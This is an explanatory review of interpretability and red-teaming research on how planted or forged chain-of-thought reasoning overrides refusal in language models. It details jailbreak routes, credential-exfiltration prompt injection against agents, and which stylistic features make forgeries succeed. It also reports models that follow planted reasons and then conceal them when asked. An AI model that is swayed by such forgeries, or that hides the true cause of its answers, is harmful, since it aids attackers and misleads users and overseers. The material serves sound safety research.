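# How attacker-supplied reasoning overrides refusal inside language models

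## Refusal, harmfulness and the reasoning phase

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. A refusal usually contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a harmful request anyway. Researchers score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with under the attack.

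A reasoning model writes out its working between the user's message and its final answer. This stretch is called the reasoning phase, the text in it is the chain of thought (CoT), and one instance of that text is a reasoning trace. Developers have used this phase for safety. For example, OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to go over safety policies in its chain of thought, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2026). But if attackers can insert reasoning of their choosing into this phase, or get the model to treat their text as its own reasoning, the model may comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. To explain why, researchers look at the numbers inside the model as it reads, especially a signal that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse it.

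### One stream of tokens

A model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text roughly the size of a short word. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as a single continuous stream that holds the system's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages the model has fetched and its own earlier reasoning. Special tokens called role labels mark where each stretch of text begins and ends and whom it comes from. The software around the model inserts them according to a fixed chat template. The labels also indicate priority. In OpenAI's harmony format, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

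For a reasoning model, the stream usually contains, in order, the system instructions, the user turn (the part labelled as coming from the user), a few label tokens that close the user turn and open the model's, the reasoning phase between its own markers, and the final answer. Researchers call these label tokens the post-instruction tokens. A model that uses tools can also resume reasoning in the middle of a turn. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a mode in which Claude models reason about each tool result before deciding what to do next.

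The model generates text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. It has no separate record of who wrote each token, so a sentence that an outsider types into the reasoning phase enters the computation in the same form as if the model had generated it there.

### Three routes into the reasoning

The most direct attack is planted reasoning, in which an attacker inserts text into the model's reasoning phase and the model continues from it. This is a form of prefill, the general name for text placed at the start of a model's own output. It requires control over the raw token stream, which anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this in their research, supplying the first sentence of the reasoning and letting open models write the rest.

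Companies that host their models can close or narrow this route. Anthropic's programming interface (API) lets a caller end a request with a partial assistant message, called a prefill, which Claude then continues, but some models don't support this and return an error. According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, prefill is also unavailable when extended thinking is on. The reasoning Claude returns to developers is encrypted, and according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. This check applies to newer models, and in some cases only to newer accounts. The company's stated aim is to stop others from training their models on Claude's reasoning, but encryption also leaves callers little room to insert reasoning of their own.

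Forged reasoning needs none of that access, only the ability to send a message or publish a page that an agent will open. The attacker imitates the style of the model's reasoning in text labeled as a user message or a tool result, such as a web page. Ye and colleagues tested this with a single message or tool output, without access to the weights and without repeated attempts. They used classifiers they call role probes to measure whether the model represents the text as the user's or as its own.

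In the remaining route, the attacker supplies no reasoning. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, put a long, harmless puzzle before the harmful request, so that the model fills its reasoning phase with its own work on the puzzle. This requires only ordinary access to the model, but it takes more persistence than a forgery sent once, because their procedure revised each prompt over several queries based on whether the model had refused and how long it had reasoned.

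### Reading and editing a model's internal state

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, every token has a running vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, which each layer reads and updates. This is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

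$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$. The attention step brings in information from tokens 1 to $i$. The MLP, a small neural network that handles one token at a time, then processes the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

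Many properties of text seem to correspond to directions in this space, and researchers commonly find these directions in two ways. One is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples a weight for each number in the vector and uses the weighted sum to estimate the probability that the property is present. The other is to calculate a difference-in-means direction, which is the average vector for one group of examples minus the average for a contrasting group. Both methods show only that the vectors contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers edit the vectors and let the model continue from them, so any change in its output is an effect of the edit. Ablation removes the part of a vector that lies along the direction, while steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction.

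In an invented example with two numbers per token, the vectors for harmful requests average (4, 5) and those for harmless requests average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction as a unit vector, (0.6, 0.8). A new token with the vector (5, 2) has a refusal component, meaning how far it extends along that direction, of 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. The harmful average has a component of 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so the new token is somewhat nearer the harmful side. Ablation subtracts 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the token's vector and leaves (2.24, −1.68), whose component is zero. Steering adds the full difference to the original vector, which gives (8, 6) and raises the component to 9.6.

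Real studies do the same calculation, but they differ in which layer and token they use. Zhao, Fu and colleagues read the refusal component at the final input token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies the method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, instead reports cosine similarity, which divides the component by the length of the token's vector (4.6 ÷ 5.39, or about 0.85, in the invented case). It also contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not, whereas Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. These two contrasts can pick out different things.

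### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi and colleagues ran the procedure on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. They averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get a candidate direction for each layer and post-instruction token, then kept the one that worked best on held-out prompts. When they ablated this direction at every layer and token, the models complied with harmful requests that they had almost always refused. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, a steered Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

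Building the ablation into the weights barely changed most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The effect on refusal varied more than the paper's title suggests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it, while the rates for Qwen 7B were 79.2% and 74.8%, respectively. Arditi and colleagues called the work an existence proof and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger.

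In a 2024 result consistent with theirs, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly alters the probabilities of the first few tokens a model writes, a condition known as shallow safety alignment. Later experiments with prefilled answers build on this finding. It is unsurprising for a chat model, since the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" comes at the first word. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the decision need not come so early in a reasoning model, because its first words are reasoning. It could come anywhere between the prompt and the answer.

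Later studies found more than one refusal direction. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions with gradient-based optimisation instead of subtracting averages. *Minionese* (2026) reports that they found cones, which are infinite families of directions that can all mediate refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of help with crimes, of requests that lack needed information and of harmless requests that look harmful. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless lookalikes were nearly orthogonal, at −0.06.

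Yet when Hawasly and Boughorbel steered along any of the eleven directions, they got much the same result. The models refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, and mainly the wording of the refusals varied. The models differed more under ablation. Half the harmful prompts in the test set were ones the model normally refused, so the refusal rate on harmful prompts started at 50%. Ablating the safety-related directions in Gemma-2-9B cut it to 15% or less. In Llama-3.1-8B it ended between 35% and 64%, depending on the direction, which is within 15 points of where it started. Adding a refusal direction is therefore a poor test of whether it is the only one, because a model may have several ways to refuse and need only one of them.

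The evidence conflicts on whether a single direction controls refusal in reasoning models. Zhao, Fu and colleagues took a direction from layer 25 of Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model. Ablating it raised attack success from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. These results suggest that one direction is nearly enough to control refusal in that model. But the blog post *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* reports that ablating a single direction was not enough in Qwen3 8B or in the same 14B model, while ablating several was. In that post, about 1,200 harmful prompts were sorted into 74 topics, and the directions for different topics had cosine similarities of only around 0.3.

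The two procedures differ enough that both reports could be right. Zhao, Fu and colleagues tried many layers and token positions and kept the direction whose removal weakened refusal most. The post used compressed versions of the models and left the first three layers unedited. It had other language models judge long outputs, because Qwen3 8B sometimes refuses early and then gives harmful content thousands of tokens later. One person ran the project on a laptop, so the 91% deserves more weight. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results fall in between. Ablation raised harmful compliance in all four of their reasoning models, but less reliably than in chat models, and it typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason, which is that refusal in the reasoning model they steered depends on the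 text of the chain of thought as well as on the direction. A fall in the refusal component is therefore good evidence that one refusal signal has weakened, but less reliable evidence about refusal as a whole.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so comparing the two groups mixes up whether a request is harmful with whether the model will refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025; a different Zhao from the puzzle study) tried to separate the two properties in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first deleted the post-instruction tokens, the part of the chat template that follows the user's message, so that the model had to answer straight after the user's last word. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2,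 from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The requests were unchanged, so refusal had depended partly on the template.

They then looked at harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. Llama-3, for instance, would not explain how to "sever" one's employment with a company. The vectors for these requests grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but by whether the model had refused at the last post-instruction token. They took a difference-in-means direction from each position, the first for harmfulness and the second for refusal. The two directions are close to unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2.

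Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore used a causal test they call reply inversion, which adds a question to the prompt asking whether the request could cause harm. The model is to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, which reverses the usual link between harm and negative wording. When they steered a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the answer flipped from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

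The two directions have opposite effects on the same question, which would be hard to explain if they were one signal measured twice. But the test relies on one-word answers, and "No" is itself a word of refusal, so the experiment is better evidence of what the harmfulness direction does than of what the refusal direction means. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also describe their work as an existence proof on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and say the two signals may be interleaved in other ways.

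Because models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, a jailbreak can act on either or both. Adding optimised strings of characters after the request, or wrapping it in a jailbreak template, weakened the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal in some cases stayed high. Rewriting the request persuasively sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests made them comply but left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. It is unclear whether attacks on reasoning work this way or change whether the model represents the request as harmful.

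### What later text can change

The attention term in the layer equation, $\mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i})$, covers only token $i$ and the tokens before it, so a token's vector never depends on later text. Text added after the prompt therefore cannot change the prompt's vectors. It can change only how the model uses them, by affecting how much later tokens attend to the request and what those tokens contribute themselves.

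Arditi and colleagues saw something similar when they placed a jailbreak string after harmful requests in Qwen 1.8B Chat. Because the string came later, it could not change the request's vectors. But the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string, and the refusal signal at the last token fell to about the level of a harmless request. This result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is, because it covers one string in one small model.

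The rule has different consequences for the three routes. Planted reasoning follows the whole prompt, including the post-instruction tokens, so it cannot change the harmfulness and refusal readings at those tokens. If the model complies, the cause lies in later tokens, and researchers have to take their readings there. Forged reasoning in the user turn comes before the post-instruction tokens, so it can change the refusal signal that forms there. When it follows the request, it cannot change the request's own vectors, but it shifts the position that counts as the last token of the instruction. The puzzle in Zhao, Fu and colleagues' attack comes before the request, so it can affect the vectors of the request's tokens, but the long reasoning it sets off comes too late to affect them.

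## What planted reasoning does to the answer

The most direct way to measure the effect of planted reasoning is to let a model continue from it and score the final answer, without looking inside the model. Most of these experiments use open-weight models.

### Borrowed reasoning and refusal

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made models continue each other's reasoning. Five of the six models were smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training them on its outputs. The sixth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, was trained on different data with a different recipe.

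The researchers gave each model the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark and had GPT-4o judge whether the final answers were safe. The 1.5B model was the least safe, with 14% safe answers. They then placed the first 200 words of its reasoning at the start of the other models' reasoning phases and let those models continue. The planted text was ordinary reasoning from a poorly aligned model, not written to argue against refusing. They repeated the procedure with reasoning from the 32B model, the safest of the five distilled models. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

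| Model | No planted text | Start of the 1.5B model's reasoning | Start of the 32B model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

The 32B model lost the most, 37 points. Peng and colleagues report an average fall of 36.4% for the four larger distilled models, but this is a mean of relative changes, and the falls ranged from 13 to 37 points. They also report that the 32B model's reasoning raised scores by an average of 91.7%. That average is less informative because it comes mostly from the 1.5B model, whose score started so low that a gain of 37 points more than tripled it. The 14B model gained less than two points.

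In the table's two control cells, the 1.5B and 32B models continued from their own reasoning, and their scores moved by about two points or less. Inserting 200 words therefore does not by itself disrupt a model, and the effect depends on the content of the text. For example, the 32B model's reasoning helped every other model but lowered Qwen3-4B's score. The 32B model, at 72%, was the safest of the distilled models but less safe than Qwen3-4B. In each case the planted text moved a model part of the way towards the safety level of the model that wrote it. With the 1.5B model's text, the shift covered between 23% and 69% of the gap.

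Over-cautious planted reasoning can also make a model refuse harmless requests it would otherwise have answered. Peng and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The 32B model gave helpful answers to 97.2% of them and Qwen3-4B to 84.0%. When the 32B model continued from Qwen3-4B's more cautious reasoning, its score fell to 88.0%, compared with 97.2% when it continued from its own. Qwen3-4B's score rose to 93.2% when it continued from the 32B model's reasoning. These results come from only one pair of models.

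Planted reasoning also affects accuracy on math problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, planting the 1.5B model's reasoning in the 32B model cut its accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%. Planting the 32B model's reasoning in the 1.5B model raised its accuracy from 77.8% to 91.2%, above the 32B model's unaided score. The smaller model probably did so well because the planted text already contained much of the solution. Some of the harmful answers may likewise have drawn on material in the planted reasoning, and a safety score cannot separate that from a change in the model's willingness to help.

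### Training a model to recover

Peng and colleagues attribute this weakness to how developers train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, which the model reaches through its own reasoning. The model therefore gets little practice at recovering from a bad start it didn't write.

To provide that practice, they trained the model on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 math problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, they filled the first 500 words of the reasoning phase with misleading text. Harmful requests got unsafe reasoning from a distilled 7B model, and harmless ones got refusal-prone reasoning from the same model after extra training on safety data alone. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model that followed the planted text to its conclusion would score badly.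 The updates applied only to tokens the trained model had written itself.

For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm but no planted text. This ordinary training raised the distilled Llama 8B from 57.8% to 96.8% safe answers on StrongREJECT, but the score fell to 79.2% when they planted a short opening from the 1.5B model's reasoning. In the same test, the 14B model fell from 99.0% to 80.5%.

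After training with planted text, the 8B model gave safe answers to 99.7% of direct requests and 98.7% of requests with planted reasoning. The 14B model's scores were 99.0% and 98.1%. The 8B model was also more helpful on XSTest than the version with ordinary training (91.9% against 78.0%), so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the models had learned only to recognise the kind of text they saw in training. The planted text in the tests came from a different model than the training text, although both were distilled Qwen models. They also trained Qwen3-4B with text written by a small Llama model, and it scored 99.7% on the planted test, against 80.2% with ordinary training. In a harsher test, they replaced the whole reasoning phase and closed it, so the model had to go straight to its answer. The 8B model still gave safe answers 98.1% of the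 time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. On a sample of 250 responses, three human annotators rated their training at 92.8% and ordinary training at 82.0%, within a point of GPT-4o's ratings.

When the model corrected itself, it often did so late. Only 31% of first self-corrections came in the first quarter of the reasoning the model wrote itself, and 12% came in the last quarter.

How closely models follow planted reasoning depends on whether training rewarded them for following it. The best evidence comes from a variant in which Peng and colleagues planted safe reasoning instead of unsafe reasoning during training. Those models ended up less safe than models trained with no planted text, apparently because they could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning already there. Planting text in every harmful prompt also worked less well than planting it in half, since models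 that always saw planted text got no practice at starting safe reasoning themselves. The experiments don't show that developers' usual training created the habit, because a model trained only to predict the next token would already tend to continue in the direction of the text before it.

### A false reason for a harmless change

When a request is harmful, it is hard to separate a model's deference to planted text from the strength of its safety training. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, avoided this problem by using requests that no model has reason to refuse. They wrote 50 prompts asking for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose them so that one item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared. They planted a first-person note in the reasoning phase with an instruction to leave that item out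 and a reason for doing so. The "plausible" reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The "extreme" ones were expressions of hatred for humans.

The researchers ran each prompt 100 times per condition on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B, which gave 15,000 answers without planted text and 30,000 with it. They then asked the models why the item was missing, and a language model judged whether each reply acknowledged the planted reason as the model's own. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

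| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, no planted text | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item listed, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Reason acknowledged, extreme | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Reason acknowledged, plausible | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The quality of the reason made little difference to the Qwen models, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the hateful reason more often than the mild one. This is hard to explain if the reasons worked by persuading the models. But the extreme notes were also more emphatic, with capital letters and a repeated instruction, and no condition gave the instruction without a reason. The study therefore doesn't show how much the reasons themselves affected the answers.

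The acknowledgement rates need more caution. In the transcripts that Hao and colleagues publish, a system prompt describes the reasoning as private and visible to the user only with the model's permission, which may discourage the model from disclosing it. They also say in one place that they asked the follow-up question about answers that had changed, and in another that they asked it about all 30,000. If they asked it about all of them, some replies concerned answers that still listed the item. Even so, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the extreme reason in only 1% of replies, so asking a model why it complied is a poor way to find out whether planted reasoning was the cause.

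### The same words in two places

None of these experiments shows that a planted argument works better in the reasoning phase than in the user turn. To test this, researchers would need to put the same false justification for a harmful request in each place and compare attack success rates. A brief literature search found no study that does this, though several come close.

The nearest study is *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025; a different Yang from the steering study). They used 200 harmful questions from HarmBench and ten short jailbreak texts. In one condition, the user asked a harmless question, and the researchers planted a harmful question and a jailbreak text in the model's reasoning phase. In the other, the user turn contained the harmful question and nearly the same jailbreak text, reworded from the user's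 point of view. Among the distilled R1 models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models resisted the user-turn attack better but the planted attack worse, so resistance to one does not imply resistance to the other.

However, this comparison changes more than the position of the jailbreak text. The harmful question moves too, so in the planted condition the model can avoid it by answering the user's harmless question. That answer counts as resistance, whereas in the other condition only a refusal does.

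Hao and colleagues placed the same hateful note in the user prompt, the system prompt or the reasoning phase of DeepSeek-R1 and asked for the five most important American presidents. The model left out Abraham Lincoln all three times. Its reasoning attributed the exclusion to the user in the first case, to "the assistant's think section" in the second and to its own decision in the third. It told the user the actual cause only when the note was in the user prompt. The case shows that the attribution changed, but it doesn't show which position has more influence, because it covers a single request with no rates and leaving out Lincoln on request is ordinary obedience.

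*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested whether reminders help models ignore stray instructions hidden in their input data. The distilled Qwen 32B ignored 46.2% of these instructions with a reminder in the prompt and 50.2% with one in the reasoning phase. The 7B model ignored 57.6% and 60.8%, respectively, while the 14B model ignored 38.4% either way. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, did better with the reminder in the prompt (36.2% against 31.4%). All four models ignored more with both reminders than with either one alone. The reasoning phase had no consistent advantage, but these reminders supported the instructions the model was meant to follow, whereas a false justification works against its safety training.

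A direct test would keep the harmful request in the user turn in both conditions, and place the justification after it in identical words, including the grammatical person. It would also need neutral text of the same length in each position, because added text can change behaviour whatever its content. If $R$ is the attack success rate with text in the reasoning phase and $U$ the rate with text in the user turn, the quantity of interest is

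$$D = (R_{\text{false}} - R_{\text{neutral}}) - (U_{\text{false}} - U_{\text{neutral}})$$

Suppose the false justification raised attack success from 10% to 50% in the reasoning phase and from 5% to 15% in the user turn. Placing it in the reasoning phase would then add 30 points beyond the effect of the words themselves.

The test would also need several models. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving an identical block of rules from the system prompt to the user turn raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash. Even with matched wording, some differences would remain. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which delivers the same cue through the user turn or a tool result, notes that the surrounding text also differs and may affect how models process the cue. The design of *Beyond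 Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral judgements, could help separate the effect of a text's placement from that of its apparent author. The study attributes a planted stance to the model itself, the user or another AI. Forged reasoning in the user turn also changes the apparent author, but does so by imitating the model's style.

### What the answer leaves undecided

When a model complies after planted reasoning, at least three different processes could have led to the same answer. The model may no longer detect that the request is harmful. It may detect the harm but have it outweighed by something else. Or it may simply be continuing the text, with harm having little effect on the output.

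Planted text cannot alter the request's own vectors, so the first possibility would have to involve how later tokens use those vectors. For instance, the planted text might lead the model to represent the request as authorised or fictional. The second possibility would resemble what Zhao, Huang and colleagues saw in their fine-tuned chat models.

Yang, Lee and colleagues give the best behavioural evidence for continuation, though on ordinary reasoning problems. The larger models identified almost perfectly when a line of reasoning was about a different question from the one shown. When the researchers planted the same reasoning in the models' own reasoning phase, accuracy fell sharply. The largest drop across all types of planted text was 92% of the original accuracy. The researchers read 30 of the 70B model's failures. The model had continued in the style of the planted text in 28 of them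 and checked its own work in 29, but it checked steps within the wrong problem and did not identify that the problem was wrong.

So a model may be able to recognise a bad line of reasoning when asked and still follow it. This doesn't establish whether a model recognises a harmful request while following planted reasoning, because it may not use in one context an ability it has in another. The recoveries suggest that it can. After the worst planted opening, the 32B model in Peng and colleagues' experiment still gave safe answers to 35% of requests, so it could still recognise those requests as harmful. The models they trained could also recover late in their reasoning.

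Measurements inside the model could separate the first two explanations. If planted text stops the model from detecting harm, the harmfulness signal should be low at the tokens after it. If the model detects the harm but the planted text suppresses refusal anyway, that signal should stay high while the refusal component falls. Continuation is compatible with either result, so testing it also requires changing the planted text. Researchers could compare an opening that starts to comply with one of equal length that argues for complying. If both work equally well, the argument is probably not what changes the answer.

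## Why models treat forged reasoning as their own

When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests, attack success rose from near zero to an average of about 60%. Unlike planted reasoning, which carries the label of the model's own reasoning, forged reasoning carries a user or tool label. A model that relied on the label would have little reason to accept forged reasoning's claim that a harmful request is allowed.

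The experiment tested harmful requests from StrongREJECT on six OpenAI models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. A separate language model wrote the forged reasoning. Without it, the models complied with 0–4% of the requests. With it, the two GPT-OSS models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the GPT-5 models with 17–52%. GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, from three other developers, complied with 74–92%.

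In a second experiment, the models acted as agents summarising a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. With the command alone, GPT-OSS-20B tried to send the file in 26% of 100 trials and the other models in 0–2%. When the page also contained forged reasoning in favour of sending it, the rates rose to 56–70%.

The OpenAI models in these tests date from 2025. In a plain-language essay on the work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report that the leading closed models now mostly withstand the attack. They think the way these models withstand it has a drawback, but this view depends on their explanation of why the attack worked.

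### What a role probe measures

A model that complies may be following text it represents as the user's, or it may have mistaken the text for its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues built their role probes to distinguish these two cases.

In ordinary conversations, text under user labels is usually questions and requests, while text under reasoning labels is usually deliberation. A probe trained on these conversations could score well by telling requests from deliberation, without learning anything about the labels. The researchers therefore removed that difference from the training data.

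For each model, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long. They made five copies of each passage and labeled each copy as a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. They ran the resulting 1,250 sequences (about 1.28 million tokens) through the model and kept the vector of every token except the label tokens. The five copies contain the same words, so any consistent difference between their vectors should come from the labels.

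The researchers also controlled for position in the sequence. A model's answer comes after its reasoning, so a probe might learn only that assistant text comes late. To prevent this, they added random filler of varying length, which put the passages at matching positions whatever their role.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For each role $r$ it learns a set of weights $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$, and it turns a token's vector $h_t$ into a probability for each role:

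$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\,w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

CoTness is the probability for the reasoning role, and Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the probabilities for the other four. For example, if a token scored 3 for reasoning and 0 for every other role, its CoTness would be $e^3/(e^3+4)$, or about 83%. A token with equal scores would get 20% for each role. High CoTness means that a token's vector resembles the vectors the model produces for text labeled as reasoning.

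The researchers trained a probe at each layer and usually report results from the middle layer. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, a kind of text not used in its training.

### The same words under different labels

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, containing two user questions and GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning and answers. With the correct labels, CoTness averaged 85% for the reasoning tokens, 3% for the user's tokens and 5% for the answers, so a probe trained on web text could pick out real reasoning.

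When the researchers then deleted every label, the former reasoning tokens still averaged 83% CoTness. The score should have collapsed, because the probe had learned only how labels change a vector. Finally, they put the whole conversation under user labels, as if a user had pasted it in. The reasoning tokens averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness, and the model's former answers averaged 92% Assistantness and 1% Userness.

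Ye and colleagues conclude that the label and the writing style push a token's vector in the same direction, and that style has the larger effect. They use the term role confusion for cases where the model internally attributes text to a source other than the one its label states. Labels and style nearly always agree during training, so a model that relied on style would rarely make mistakes. Charles Ye, who comments online as charlescye, suspects that models learn much of their sense of roles from raw text in pretraining, before developers teach them the labels, and that it is hard to override in later training.

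To check whether the result held beyond one conversation, the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies. They then put everything under tool labels to imitate an agent reading a web page that contains a command. The table gives the results for text that human users wrote.

| Model | Userness, user labels | Userness, tool labels | Toolness, tool labels |
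|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The labels raised Toolness by 6 to 15 points in every model, but style mattered far more. Relabelling affected text in the assistant's style even less, and this text kept 85–98% Assistantness under tool labels.

This replication covers user and assistant text but not reasoning. Ye and colleagues explain in their essay that linear directions separated user from assistant text well in every model they tested, but separated reasoning well in fewer of them. GPT-OSS-20B separates all the roles unusually well, so the evidence about CoTness comes mainly from a model that suits the method. The other three models support the broader claim that style outweighs labels.

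The probes also don't show whether the model records the label somewhere else. A linear probe finds the directions that best separate the roles in its training data, and the tests show that style dominates those directions. The label tokens remain in the context, and later layers can still attend to them. A second probe, trained on text whose style and label disagree, might recover the true label from the same vectors. If it did, the model would be representing the true label but failing to use it.

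The probes respond to position as well as style. In a test on GPT-OSS-20B, Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, scrambled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt at token 100. Unlabelled text at the start scored close to 100% Systemness, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. The model seems to have learned that system text comes first, and position outweighs the label. This may help explain why models sometimes let a user's instruction override the system's. On 160 prompts with conflicting instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness before the model had written anything predicted which instruction it would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The number of tokens in the prompt had an AUROC of only 0.59.

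### Absurd reasons and plain wording

If the model treats forged reasoning as its own, the style of that reasoning should matter a great deal and the quality of its argument very little. Ye and colleagues tested these predictions by varying style and argument quality separately.

To test the argument, the researchers had the forgeries justify compliance with irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the user's shirt or a lucky coin. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. This matches the result for the Qwen models in Hao and colleagues' study of planted reasoning. The reason given hardly mattered, but the stated conclusion may have mattered a lot, since even the absurd forgeries concluded that the request was allowed.

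To test the effect of style, researchers had a language model rewrite each forgery in more ordinary prose, with instructions to keep the content the same. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in all six models.

This is the closest the literature comes to comparing reasoning with an argument made by the user. Both versions appear in the user turn, after the same request, and give the same justification. The models rarely accept it when it is written in ordinary prose, as a user might argue it. It succeeds about six times as often when it is written in the style of the model's reasoning. This comparison changes the apparent author but not the position of the text, whereas the test of planted reasoning proposed above would change the position but not the wording.

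The researchers also changed one aspect of the style at a time and measured CoTness alongside attack success.

| What the rewriting changed | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The most characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| The five most characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

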